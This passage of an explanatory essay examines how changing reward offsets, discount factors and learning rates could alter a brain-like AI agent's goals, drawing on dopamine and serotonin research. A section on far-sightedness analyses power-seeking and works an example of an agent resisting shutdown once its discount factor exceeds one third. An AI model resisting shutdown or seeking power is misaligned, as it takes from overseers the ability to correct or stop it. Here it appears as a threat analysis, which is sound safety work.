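*Modulation of Dopamine for Adaptive Learning* (Inglis, Valentin and Ashby, 2020) proposes a way the brain could adjust k. Normally, only about half of the dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, one of the main dopamine sources, fire spontaneously, and only those can respond to a prediction error with a burst. In the model, signals from the hippocampus release more dopamine neurons from inhibition, so the same error produces more dopamine. The model fitted results from two studies of single neurons and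 one of dopamine release. In a stable environment, a drug that acted only through this mechanism would change how quickly an animal learned its goals but not which values it finally learned.

### Adding a constant to every prediction error

Now suppose that extra dopamine adds the same amount b to every prediction error:

δ = r + b + γV(next) − V

The agent can't distinguish b from a small reward on every step. Its estimates rise until they include all the future b's as well, which come to

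b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ)

Adding a constant b to every reward raises the value of an endless future by b/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With b = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the increase is 0.1/0.01 = 10, so a small constant can far exceed the values an agent had before. But if every option leads to an endless future, they all gain the same 10. Options worth 1.0 and 0.8 become 11.0 and 10.8, and an agent using softmax choice with inverse temperature β = 5 still picks the better one 73% of the time.

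The result is different when episodes end after unequal numbers of steps. An episode of n steps collects only b(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) from the added constant, so long episodes gain more than short ones. For example, suppose a trial ends when the rat eats, and the rat can reach food worth 1.0 either in one step or by a detour of 20 steps. At γ = 0.99, the direct route is worth 1.0 and the detour 0.83. With b = 0.1, the direct route rises to 1.1 and the detour to 0.83 + 1.82 = 2.65, so the rat takes the detour. It would prefer a detour of any length once b exceeded (1 − γ)/γ times the value of the food, or just over 0.01 here, because each extra step would then add more reward than the delay took away. If the rat is free never to eat, wandering forever is worth 10 at b = 0.1, so it will never eat.

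A negative constant does the opposite and makes the rat hurry to end the trial, even for a worse meal. Without a constant, the rat prefers food worth 1.0 after five steps (value 0.96) to food worth 0.3 after one step (value 0.3). At b = −0.2, the value of the better meal falls to −0.02 and that of the quick meal to 0.1, so the rat prefers the quick one.

The effect of adding a constant b also depends on what happens after an episode ends. In the standard definition, which Skalse and colleagues use, the agent receives no more reward after it reaches a terminal state. If it kept receiving b between trials, every route would again gain the same 10, and the detour would lose its advantage. An animal's life continues after each meal, so a constant should matter most where an option really does end future reward, or where an engineer has divided a task into episodes.

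### An error that learning cannot cancel

In all four cases, the agent's predictions eventually catch up with the change, provided learning stays stable. The neuroscientist David Redish proposed that addictive drugs prevent this. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), he started from the fact that cocaine and some other drugs raise dopamine directly, whatever the animal expected. With a drug effect of size D, and the symbols used so far, his prediction error is

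δ = the larger of [r + γV(next) − V + D] and D

The minimum of D is essential to the model. If the drug merely added D to the error, then with a natural reward of 1.0 and D = 0.025, the values Redish used, the estimate would settle at 1.025, as it would for a slightly larger natural reward. Because the error can never fall below D, the estimate never settles. At a learning rate of 0.1, it reaches 1.0 after about 36 doses and then climbs by 0.0025 with every further dose. An agent that began by preferring a natural reward of 1.5 would come to prefer the drug after roughly 240 doses, although each dose still brought a natural reward of only 1.0.

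In Redish's simulations, agents with more experience of the drug chose it over the same alternative more often. As the cost of a choice rose, they cut back on natural rewards almost twice as steeply as on the drug. A larger alternative reward could still draw them away from the drug at any stage, which fits the partial success of treatments that give people vouchers for not using drugs. Redish thought it very unlikely that values grow without limit in a brain. When he made dopamine 1% less effective with each dose, the values stayed finite and the simulated behaviour was similar.

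Blocking is a standard result in animal learning. If a tone already predicts food and the experimenter adds a light, the animal learns little about the light, because the food causes no prediction error. According to the model, a drug that always causes an error should make the animal learn about the light as well. Panlilio and colleagues tested this with cocaine in 2007 but found ordinary blocking.

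Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, describes a second experiment that went against his model. Marks and colleagues trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. On his model, the remaining lever should have kept gaining value with every dose, however small, but the rats' behaviour did not fit this.

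*The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor in the Development of Nicotine Dependence?* (Jaffe, Pham and colleagues, 2014) argued that cocaine was the wrong drug for the test. Cocaine keeps dopamine active for longer after release but tends to quieten the neurons that release it, whereas nicotine increases the bursts thought to carry the prediction error. The team gave rats either food or nicotine as a reward. For ten days, half of each group received a cue (a light or a tone) together with the reward, and the other half received the two separately. For four more days, every group received a second cue with the reward. The rats could then press a lever that turned on the second cue, and the team measured that lever's share of all presses, with 50% as chance.

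With food, the first cue blocked learning about the second. Rats without a predictive first cue made 69% of their presses on the lever, against 59% for rats that had one. With nicotine, the figures were 55% and 57%, which gave no sign of blocking, but neither was clearly above chance, so the rats may have learned too little about the second cue for there to be much to block. The difference between food and nicotine also fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.08).

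The more suggestive result came from the seven rats that had responded most strongly to the first nicotine cue. They made 74% of their presses for the second cue, compared with 50% among the weakest responders, and food-trained rats showed no such difference. Redish thinks this matches his model's prediction for the minority of animals that become addicted, and suggests that models in which animals maintain a steady drug level may describe the rest. Seven rats selected by an earlier test are weak evidence for this interpretation, and the model has failed as a general account of how drugs change value.

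Tests of how much animals value drugs give inconsistent results. In one common test, the first dose takes one lever press, and each later dose takes twice as many as the one before. Rats will press more for cocaine than for saccharin, a sweetener, on this test. But when Serge Ahmed's laboratory let the same rats choose between the two, they reliably took the saccharin. Redish suggests that the tests engage different decision systems, probably habit in one and planning in the other, which value cocaine differently. Later work found a subset of rats that chose cocaine even when offered both. An engineer who tested only how hard a retuned agent worked for something could likewise miss what the agent would give it up for.

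Long-term users may also have weaker error signals in general. Medical Xpress' *Perception—but not expectation—of reward is altered in people with cocaine addiction* (2023) reports that people with cocaine addiction expected about as much from rewards as others did, but had much weaker dopamine-linked signals when the rewards came. The team inferred these signals from brain imaging rather than recording dopamine directly. Rutgers' *Amid Cocaine Addiction, the Brain Struggles to Evaluate Which Behaviors Will Be Rewarding* adds that the change probably makes it harder for users to judge how much they would gain from doing something else. If the weaker signal only multiplies the error by a smaller number, users would unlearn a drug habit more slowly but end up with the same values.

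### Wanting without relearning

The goals of Redish's agent drift with each dose, because dopamine affects them only through learning. In Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson's theory of incentive salience, dopamine has a more immediate role. The theory separates "liking", the pleasure a reward brings, from "wanting", the pull that a reward or its cue exerts. Changing dopamine in rats altered how strongly they sought a reward but not their facial expressions of pleasure when they tasted it. According to the theory, each time an animal meets a cue, its brain recalculates wanting from what the animal has learned and the current state of its body and brain.

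Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, put this into equations by adding a factor κ for the animal's current state. There are two versions:

wanting = κr + γV(next)  
wanting = r + log κ + γV(next)

Here r is the learned value of the reward that the cue directly signals. At κ = 1 both formulas give the ordinary learned value. A higher κ means a stronger appetite or a more reactive dopamine system, and each appetite has its own κ. Changing κ does not change the stored values.

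The multiplying version differs from multiplying every reward by c because κ multiplies only the reward directly ahead, not the value of later ones. If this version determined the rat's choice in the original maze, wanting would be 4κ for the near food on the left and still 9 for the far food on the right. With κ above 2.25, the rat would take the near food, even though its appetite was for food in general and both arms offered food. It would go right again as soon as κ returned to normal.

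Zhang and colleagues tested this version in rats that had learned a sequence of two cues followed by sugar. They gave some of the rats repeated large doses of amphetamine, waited a month, and recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, part of the brain's reward circuitry. The formula gives κr for the second cue and only γr for the first, so extra dopamine should mainly strengthen the response to the second. Both the earlier course of amphetamine and a fresh dose on the day of recording had this effect, without any retraining.

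Multiplying by a positive κ cannot turn dislike into desire. If a cue for very salty water has a learned value of −1.3, then κ = 5 makes it −6.5, and a rat that badly needs salt would avoid the cue even more strongly. A negative κ would reverse the sign but also the order, so the most disgusting of several salt solutions would become the most attractive. Adding log κ instead avoids both problems. With κ = 5 and natural logarithms, this adds 1.6 and raises the cue's value from −1.3 to +0.3. Zhang and colleagues say that multiplying rewards by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but for an added constant this is true only if episodes never end or all last equally long.

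Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, looked for such a reversal in 12 rats. A metal lever slid into the cage with a sound, and then water about three times as salty as the sea flowed into the rat's mouth through a tube. A second lever was followed by sugar water in the same way, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats quickly learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

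After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic severe sodium shortage, a state the animals had never been in. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their response to the other two levers did not change. The rats had not yet tasted the salt in their new state, so they had no prediction error from which to learn that it was now pleasant. When the researchers gave them the salt water later that day, the rats reacted with pleasure, but the lever did not become more attractive.

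Once the rats had recovered their sodium balance, the lever lost some of its appeal, although they had not tasted the very salty water again. This supports the idea that wanting depends on the current state. The rats did not fully return to their old behaviour, possibly because they had by then tasted the salt water as pleasant and learned from it. They also had free access to a weaker salt solution while they recovered.

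The researchers changed the rats' need for salt and did not manipulate dopamine directly. In separate rats, combining salt shortage with the lever greatly increased a marker of neural activity in several reward areas, including the one that contains dopamine neurons. This fits the theory but does not show that dopamine caused the reversal. The reversal is still strong evidence against any account in which cues attract an animal only through values stored from past rewards. A planner could produce the same reversal if its model of the world included the taste that follows each lever and its innate reward for that taste depended on the body's current needs.

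Robinson and Berridge point out that learned actions have often behaved differently. In some earlier experiments, rats newly short of sodium did not turn to actions that had once produced salt until they had tasted salt again in that state. In others, they immediately pressed more on a lever that experimenters had paired distinctively with salt. A brain-like AI that combined both kinds of learning might therefore be drawn to a cue as soon as an engineer changed one of its drives, but keep planning around the reward's old value until it experienced the reward again.

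## Changing the discount rate

Lowering the discount factor γ reduces the weight of distant rewards more than that of near ones, so it can change which option is best for an agent even though the rewards and the agent's knowledge of the world stay the same. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best option unchanged.

### The threshold for a single choice

Suppose an agent can take 0.5 units of reward now or wait six steps for 1.0. Waiting is worth γ⁶, so the agent should wait whenever γ is above about 0.891, where γ⁶ equals 0.5. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.90 reduces the value of waiting from 0.94 to 0.53, but the agent still waits. Lowering γ further to 0.88 reduces that value to 0.46, and the agent then takes the smaller reward every time.

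With softmax choice, the agent waits less often as γ falls, rather than switching abruptly. At an inverse temperature of β = 5, an agent that has learned the values for each setting waits on 90% of trials at γ = 0.99, 54% at γ = 0.90 and 46% at γ = 0.88. An engineer could tell from the falling percentage that a threshold was close, but would get no such warning from an agent that always takes the best option.

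For a choice between one small reward now and one larger reward n steps later, the threshold is (small/large)^(1/n). If the larger reward in the example were 60 steps away, the threshold would be 0.989, and at 600 steps it would be 0.9988. The threshold is also higher when the rewards are closer in size. For a reward of 0.99 now against 1.0 in six steps, it is 0.998. An agent with many long-term goals may therefore have many thresholds just below 1.

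OIST's *Meta-Learning* suggests setting γ to 1 − 1/n when the goal is about n steps away. For a goal six steps away, that gives 0.83, so at the start the goal is worth only a third of its full value. That may be enough for an agent to learn to reach the goal, but this agent would give up the goal for the immediate reward of 0.5.

### Finitely many thresholds

The same pattern holds in any decision problem with finitely many states and actions. The value of a policy from a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies are equal either at every γ or at only finitely many points. Only finitely many policies assign one fixed action to each state, and one of these is always optimal. Pitera and Stettner (2026) explain in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* that the range of γ therefore splits into a finite number of segments, each with its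 own optimal policy, so changing γ within a segment doesn't change the optimal policy.

A preference can disappear and come back as γ rises. In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) give an example in which one option gives a reward of 1 now, while another gives nothing now, 6 after one step and −8 after two. The second option is worth 6γ − 8γ². Below γ = 0.25 the agent chooses the first option, because the 6 is too heavily discounted. Between 0.25 and 0.5 it prefers the second, and above 0.5 it returns to the first, because the later loss brings the second option's value back below 1. An engineer who tested this agent only at 0.2 and 0.6 would see the same choice both times and miss the change between them.

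Grand-Clément and Petrik proved that two policies can alternate in this way over any odd number of intervals, with the boundaries in any chosen places. Such cases need rewards that repeatedly switch between favouring one option and the other. By Descartes' rule of signs, there cannot be more thresholds than sign changes in the step-by-step difference between the two reward streams. The choice between 0.5 now and 1.0 later has one sign change, and the example with the loss has two.

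Above the last threshold, raising γ further makes no difference. The mathematician David Blackwell showed in 1962 that some policy remains optimal for every γ close enough to 1, and Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the point above which all optimal policies are of this kind. It is 0.891 for the choice between 0.5 and 1.0. They proved that it exists in every finite problem and that it lies below

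1 − 1 / (2N^(N/2+2) (L + 1)^N), with N = 2n − 1 and L = 2n · r · m^(2n) · 4^n

Here n is the number of states, m is a common denominator for all rewards and probabilities, and r is the largest numerator among the rewards. The choice between rewards of 0.5 and 1.0 requires eight states to represent, and doubling both rewards makes them whole numbers without affecting the choice. The formula then puts the threshold below 1 − 5 × 10⁻¹⁰⁷, a correct bound but so close to 1 that it is of little use.

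A much tighter limit comes from Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*. Earlier proofs compared every pair of policies, and they showed that it is enough to compare policies that differ in a single state. Their result uses the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which falls to 0 as γ rises to 1. At the Blackwell threshold,

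ρ ≥ 1 / (4W · M^(n−1) · C)

where W is the largest reward in absolute value, M is the common denominator of the probabilities, and C is the largest number of ways to choose a subset of one fixed size from n + 1 items. For the eight-state problem W = 2, M = 1 and C = 126, so the threshold is at most 0.999.

Chance can still put the threshold extremely close to 1. In a ten-state version of a problem constructed by Allamigeon and colleagues, the agent can stay at the start for a reward of 0 or take a reward of −1 to try for nine successes in a row, each with a probability of 0.1. Any failure sends it back to the start. If it succeeds, it receives a reward of 1 on every step forever. Each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, so trying is worthwhile only if those future rewards are together worth about a billion, which requires a γ above roughly 1 − 10⁻⁹. Agents at γ = 0.99 and γ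 = 0.99999999 both stay at the start, while an agent slightly above the threshold tries repeatedly. In problems without chance, the highest known thresholds approach 1 more slowly as states are added, and a gap remains between them and the proven limit.

These results cannot establish a safe range of γ for a brain-like AI, because the limits weaken quickly as states are added, and a learning system with a rich model of the world would have an enormous number of states. The results do show that changing γ from 0.99 to 0.999 is not necessarily a small change. It raises the number of future steps that count, roughly 1/(1 − γ), from 100 to 1,000.

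The division into segments also assumes that the agent cares only about average reward. Pitera and Stettner explain why the division fails for a risk-sensitive agent, which also cares how much its total reward might vary. Discounting shrinks later rewards, so the agent acts as if it were less sensitive to risk in later gambles. The best action in the same state can then depend on how many steps have passed, and there are infinitely many policies that depend on time in this way. The agent's choices can therefore change over time even when every setting stays fixed, which an observer could mistake for drift.

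### How quickly a new horizon takes effect

A planner that recomputes values at each choice would immediately respond to the cut from 0.99 to 0.88 and take the small reward. An agent that acts on stored values still values waiting at 0.94. Suppose it always takes the option with the higher stored value, learns at α = 0.1 and updates each step of the path once per trip. The first trip at the new setting lowers the value of waiting only to 0.93. Because the change has to spread back from the reward, the agent makes 70 trips for the larger reward before the value of waiting drops below 0.5.

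Raising γ may have no effect on such an agent. If it learned with γ at 0.88, it has stored a value of 0.46 for waiting and 0.5 for taking the small, immediate reward. After an engineer raises γ to 0.99, waiting is worth 0.94, but the agent keeps taking the small reward and won't learn this unless it explores the longer path.

### How a means becomes an end

Agents often receive extra reward for intermediate steps, such as picking up a key that opens a chest of food. With potential shaping, these extra rewards cancel out and leave the best policy unchanged, provided the shaping and the agent use the same γ. Suppose an engineer designs the shaping for γ₀ and later changes the agent's discount factor to γ₁. The extra reward on each step then splits into two parts:

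γ₀Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₀ − γ₁)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is correct shaping for the new setting and cancels as before. The remaining term, (γ₀ − γ₁)Φ(s′), works like ordinary reward for being in a state with high potential. If the agent stays where the potential is Φ, this term adds up to a discounted total of (γ₀ − γ₁)Φ/(1 − γ₁). With γ₀ = 0.99 and γ₁ = 0.9, the agent gets 0.09Φ per step and 0.9Φ in total.

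The agent gains because lowering γ shrinks the value of later penalties but not the immediate bonus. Moving from a state with no potential to one with potential Φ brings a bonus of 0.99Φ, and each later step there brings a penalty of 0.01Φ. At γ = 0.99, the discounted penalties total 0.99Φ, which cancels the bonus exactly. At γ = 0.9, they total only 0.09Φ, leaving the agent with a net gain of 0.9Φ.

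Suppose holding the key has a potential of 5, the chest contains food worth 4, and opening it uses up the key. An agent standing at the chest gets 4 − 5 = −1 for opening it and loses 0.05 for each step it keeps the key. At γ = 0.99, the total discounted loss from keeping the key forever is 5, so the agent opens the chest. At γ = 0.9, that loss is only 0.5, so the agent keeps the key and never gets the food. The switch happens at γ = 0.95. Impatience cannot explain the switch, because the food is available immediately and an agent without the shaping would take it at any γ.

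The agent comes to value the key for its own sake here because the key's potential, 5, is higher than the value of the food it can be used to get. At γ = 0.9, an agent at the chest would hoard the key only if the key's potential were above 4/0.9, or about 4.4. While γ stays at 0.99, an exaggerated potential does not affect the best policy, so the engineer could not detect the error from the agent's final behaviour in training.

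Accurate potentials have the opposite effect. If Φ in every state equals the best value attainable at γ₀, each step of the policy that was optimal at γ₀ earns a combined reward of zero on average, and no other action earns more. That policy therefore stays optimal at every new γ. Intermediate rewards can protect a long-term goal from a shorter horizon, but only if they were accurate when the engineer fixed them.

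Raising γ makes the residue negative. If an engineer built the shaping for a γ of 0.9 and then raised the agent's γ to 0.99, the agent would receive a penalty of 0.5 for each step it carried the key. With the chest about 20 steps away, the food would still be worth about 3.2 when the agent picked up the key, but the penalties would outweigh it, so the agent would leave the key alone.

The residue lasts only if the intermediate rewards are fixed, for example in the code that supplies reward. The prediction error has the same form as shaping, with the learned value V in place of Φ, but an agent that is still learning revises V after γ changes, so the mismatch fades with experience.

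### Far-sightedness and keeping options open

Staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping options open help with many goals, but most of the benefit comes later. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues defined the power of a state, roughly, as the average value an agent could achieve from there across many possible reward functions. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open. For agents with γ close to 1, this includes avoiding shutdown, which they model as a state the agent can never leave.

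A small example shows how γ affects an agent's choice. One door leads straight to a room where the agent must stay forever. Another leads to a hallway with no reward, where the agent can choose among three such rooms. Suppose the reward per step in each room is a random number between 0 and 1. The best of three such numbers averages 0.75, and the hallway delays it by one step, so the hallway is the better choice for a fraction 0.75γ of reward functions. That is 68% at γ = 0.9 and 23% at γ = 0.3, and the hallway is better for most reward functions only when γ is above 2/3. A particular agent has only one reward function and therefore one threshold. If the single room gives 0.6 per step and the best room off the hallway gives 0.8, the agent chooses the hallway once γ exceeds 0.75.

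How the rewards are drawn matters as much as γ. If the single room's reward ranged from 0 to 2, the hallway would be better for a fraction 0.375γ of reward functions, which is never a majority. An AI's goals come from its training and innate reward, and may not resemble a random draw. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that randomly chosen desires favour choices that leave more options later, but concluded that such biases give at best weak support for expecting catastrophe from advanced AI.

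The theorems also concern optimal policies in fully observable environments. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli acknowledged in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022) that real environments are not fully observable and that trained agents need not be close to optimal. They extended the argument to a broader class of decision-makers, including some that learn from experience.

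Raising γ could therefore give an agent a new reason to avoid shutdown, with no change to its reward. Lowering γ is an unreliable way to remove that reason. Suppose an agent expects 1 unit of reward on every future step unless someone switches it off, and preventing the shutdown would reduce its current reward by 0.5. Resisting increases its total discounted reward if γ/(1 − γ) is greater than 0.5, which is true for any γ above one third. When γ is one third, a reward six steps away keeps about 0.1% of its value, so the agent would lose nearly all its long-term goals before it lost this motive to resist.

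### Serotonin and patience

If serotonin sets γ, as Doya proposed, low serotonin should make people and animals choose smaller, earlier rewards. Some lesion studies support this. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us*, a review of models relevant to antidepressants, cites an experiment in which rats with damage to the serotonin system were less willing to wait for a larger reward than rats given sham surgery.

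Researchers lower serotonin in people by giving them a drink without tryptophan, the amino acid from which the body makes serotonin. Tanaka, Schweighofer and colleagues (2007), in *Serotonin Differentially Regulates Short- and Long-Term Prediction of Rewards*, gave 12 healthy men a drink with no tryptophan, a standard amount or an excess, on three days at least a week apart. Six hours after each drink, the men lay in a brain scanner and chose between 0.8 ml of an isotonic drink and 3.2 ml that usually took longer to arrive. The expected wait was about 2 to 11 seconds for the small reward and about 8 to 30 seconds for the large one.

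The researchers calculated the value of the coming reward at six discount factors, from 0.6 to 0.99 per 2.5-second step, and looked for brain activity that followed each version. After the standard drink, activity in the striatum matched all six, with low discount factors towards the bottom of the region and high ones towards the top. After the drink without tryptophan, only the versions from 0.6 to 0.8 matched significantly, in the lower part. After the drink with excess tryptophan, only those from 0.9 to 0.99 did, in the upper part.

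However, the men's choices did not change. Every participant chose a mixture of small and large rewards over a wide range of delays, so a substantial shift in the γ behind their choices should have changed that mixture. With 12 people, the test could have missed a small effect. The brain result also distinguishes the six values of γ less precisely than it appears to, because the predictions for neighbouring values rise and fall together.

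A year later, the same group did find a change in behaviour. *Low-Serotonin Levels Increase Delayed Reward Discounting in Humans* (Schweighofer, Bertin and colleagues, 2008) reports that people with lowered serotonin chose the small reward more often and discounted delayed reward more steeply. But *Serotonin depletion induces ‘waiting impulsivity’* reports that tryptophan depletion had no effect on answers to a questionnaire about delayed rewards, though it made volunteers more impulsive on a reaction-time task. *The Role of Serotonin in the Regulation of Patience and Impulsivity*, a review, separates failing to hold back an action from choosing a smaller, earlier reward, and calls the results on choice contradictory. Changing γ should affect choice most directly, so evidence from reaction-time tasks gives Doya's proposal little support.

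Serotonin might also change patience by shifting control between planning and habit, without altering γ in either. Two earlier studies found effects on that balance, but *Arbitration between model-free and model-based control is not affected by transient changes* reports no effect from altering serotonin through diet.

Experiments on mice allow much finer control. OIST's *Fed Up with Waiting?* (2014) describes an experiment in which Kayoko Miyazaki, Katsuhiko Miyazaki and Doya trained five mice to hold their noses in a hole until food arrived after 3, 6 or 9 seconds. On a quarter of trials, no food came. On half of the trials, the researchers used light to activate serotonin neurons during the wait. The mice coped well with 3 and 6 seconds with or without activation, but they gave up before 9 seconds less often with it. When no food came, they waited an average of 17.5 seconds with activation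 and 12.0 seconds without it.

If the stimulation was rewarding, it could have produced the same result without changing γ, because adding a constant to the reward for each moment of waiting favours longer waits. Fonseca, Murakami and Mainen, working in a separate laboratory, tested this in *Activation of Dorsal Raphe Serotonergic Neurons Promotes Waiting but Is Not Reinforcing* (2015). Activating the neurons again lengthened waiting, but the mice neither sought the stimulation nor avoided it.

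A higher γ still doesn't easily explain the long waits without food. Food never arrived later than 9 seconds, so a mouse with a perfect sense of time would have known by then that none was coming, and zero expected food is worth zero at any γ. Doya's group now favours an explanation that fits better, in which serotonin makes a mouse overestimate its chance of food. Suppose a mouse has waited until it thinks only 10% of food deliveries come later. If it started with the correct belief that 75% of trials bring food, it should now put the chance at 0.075/(0.075 + 0.25), or 23%. If serotonin had raised its starting belief to 95%, it should put the chance at 66%, and waiting longer would make sense.

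*Serotonergic projections to the orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal cortices differentially modulate waiting* describes a later experiment that changed how predictable the delay was while keeping its average at 6 seconds. The delay was always 6 seconds, varied between 4, 6 and 8, or varied between 2, 6 and 10. At γ = 0.9 per second, food is worth 0.53 of its full value with the fixed delay and 0.56 with the widest range, so discounting would explain little difference in behaviour. Yet Doya and colleagues report that stimulating serotonin release in the medial prefrontal cortex lengthened waiting only when the timing was uncertain.

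Serotonin's effect also depends on the kind of task. Doya and colleagues note that serotonin release in the nucleus accumbens did not lengthen waiting in their own task but made animals choose larger, later rewards in another laboratory's choice task. *The differential effect of optogenetic serotonergic manipulation on sustained motor actions* compares waiting still with pressing a lever repeatedly for delayed food. A single global γ would apply to both, but activating serotonin neurons clearly lengthened waiting and had only a subtle effect on pressing. Inhibiting them shortened waiting without affecting pressing.

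### Many discount rates in one brain

Two 2025 papers in *Nature* suggest that the brain may not have a single γ to change. Paul Masset and colleagues, in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, recorded dopamine neurons in mice performing two tasks and found that the neurons discounted future reward at different rates. A neuron's rate in one task correlated with its rate in the other, which suggests that the rate is a property of the cell. Margarida Sousa and colleagues, in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, also found that neurons differed in how they discounted reward, and in how sensitive they were to its size. The team could reconstruct a map of how much reward the mouse expected, and when, from less than half a second of neural activity after a cue.

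Storing values at several discount rates preserves information that a single value loses. Suppose an agent expects one reward of unknown size and delay, and has stored a value of 0.531 at γ = 0.9 and 0.941 at γ = 0.99. The ratio of the two values is 1.77, which equals (0.99/0.9)⁶, so the reward must be six steps away and have a size of 1.0. An agent able to do this calculation could work out the reward's value at any other γ without new experience, so it would respond to retuning as quickly as a planner, at least for simple rewards like this one.

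If the agent instead averages its values, its preferences can reverse as time passes. An agent that gives equal weight to γ = 0.6 and γ = 0.99 values a reward of 1.0 in six steps at 0.494, so it would rather take 0.5 now. If both rewards are ten steps further away, the larger is worth 0.43 and the smaller 0.23, so the agent plans to wait for the larger one, then switches to the smaller one as the rewards get closer. An agent with a single γ never does this, because its preference depends only on the six steps between the rewards.

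Retuning such an agent could mean changing only the weights on its discount rates, not the rates themselves, which is one way to interpret the shift in striatal activity that Tanaka and colleagues found. Raising the weight on γ = 0.99 from 50% to 51% is enough to make the agent wait for the larger reward when the smaller one is available now. When both rewards are ten steps further away, the agent prefers the larger one at any weight above 1%. An engineer who tested the agent only on distant rewards could lower the weight from 51% to 2% and see no change in its choices.

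## Changing the learning rate

Changing the learning rate α affects how an agent estimates an option's value but not the value itself, because α is not part of the definition of value. Lowering γ or scaling one drive does change the value. Goals should therefore survive a change in α better than a change in those settings, and in the simplest agents they do. They are more likely to drift when an agent stops sampling some of its options, learns more from good surprises than from bad ones, or stores everything it knows in one neural network.

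### Jitter in a table of values

Suppose an agent stores a separate value for each option, and two options pay 1.0 and 0.8 on average. Individual payments vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the agent keeps sampling both options, its estimates centre on 1.0 and 0.8 whether α is 0.01 or 0.5. A larger α gives more weight to the latest payment, so the estimates reach the averages sooner but then wander further from them. If payments have variance σ², the variance of an estimate settles at

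α/(2 − α) × σ²

The estimates therefore have a standard deviation of 0.11 at α = 0.1 and 0.29 at α = 0.5. With normally distributed payments, the lesser option has the higher estimate 11% of the time at α = 0.1, 31% at α = 0.5, and about once in 30,000 checks at α = 0.01.

These swaps don't last, because each new reward at α = 0.5 halves the influence of all the earlier ones. At α = 0.1, that takes six or seven rewards. An engineer who checked the estimates hundreds of times would usually find the old ranking, but a single check at α = 0.5 would show the wrong favourite almost a third of the time.

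Chance can change a preference permanently if the agent learns only about the options it takes. Suppose the worse option now gives a reward of exactly 0.8 every time, and the agent always takes the option with the higher estimate. Once the better option's estimate falls below 0.8, the agent switches and never switches back, because it no longer updates that estimate and the other stays at 0.8. The agent gets stuck after roughly 100 visits on average at α = 0.1, but only after hundreds of millions at α = 0.01. Lowering α again afterwards would not help, although occasional exploration would.

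Engineers often start training with a high learning rate and reduce it later, which gives fast progress first and steady values afterwards. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance* (Njaradi, Latham and colleagues, 2026) derives the best schedule for a learner when learning faster takes more effort. The rate should be proportional to the square root of the gap between current and final performance, so it falls to zero as the learner masters the task. A rate that starts at 0.1 would fall to 0.01 by the time 1% of the initial gap remains. An agent trained this way would reach maturity with α close to zero, and raising α would expose its settled values to noise again. The derivation assumes that the task stays the same, but an agent in a changing world needs some capacity to learn.

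### Learning more from good surprises

So far, one α has applied to every prediction error. Now suppose that the agent learns from good surprises at a rate α₊ and from bad ones at α₋. A gamble pays 1 half the time and nothing otherwise. When it pays, the estimate V rises by α₊(1 − V), and when it doesn't, V falls by α₋V. These changes balance on average when

V = α₊/(α₊ + α₋)

When the two learning rates are equal, the agent values the gamble at 0.5, less than a sure payment of 0.6. The value of the sure payment stays at 0.6 whatever the rates, because the agent makes no more prediction errors once it has learned to expect it. The two options have equal value when α₊ is 1.5 times α₋. Above that ratio the gamble is worth more, with a value of 0.67 at a ratio of 2 and 0.75 at a ratio of 3. Only the ratio matters, so doubling both rates doesn't change these values.

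This is drift, because the agent now gives up a sure reward for a chance that pays less on average, and it will do the same wherever it meets a similar choice. The distortion is larger for rare events. If the gamble pays with probability p, its value settles at

V = pα₊/(pα₊ + (1 − p)α₋)

A 1% chance of winning 1 is worth 0.01 on average, but an agent with a ratio of 10 values it at about 0.09. The same agent values a 1% chance of losing 1 at about −0.001, a tenth of the true average of −0.01. An engineer who made an agent respond more strongly to better-than-expected outcomes would also make it underestimate rare disasters, and might not notice until one occurred.

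Models of the striatum suggest that dopamine may affect this balance. The direct pathway promotes actions and the indirect pathway suppresses them. In 2014 Anne Collins and Michael Frank proposed a model in which the direct pathway learns mainly from positive prediction errors and the indirect pathway from negative ones. The agent chooses by weighing one against the other. Extra dopamine at the moment of choice gives more weight to the direct pathway, and so to what the agent has learned about gains. In this model a drug could make an agent bolder immediately, while a change in α₊ or α₋ would affect its choices only gradually, as it learned.

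Recordings from mice fit part of this account. Shin, Kim and Jung (2018), in *Differential coding of reward and movement information*, found that as expected reward value rose, direct-pathway neurons tended to become more active and indirect-pathway neurons less active. But *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* identifies a problem with the learning rules in such models. Under these rules, a dopamine dip after a bad outcome strengthens whatever indirect-pathway activity was under way, which would reinforce the pattern that led to that outcome. In the paper's own model, learning works if choosing an action activates both the neurons that promote it and those that suppress it, and striatal recordings support this. The two pathways may therefore still learn from opposite errors, but it would be premature to treat a dopamine drug as a way of raising α₊.

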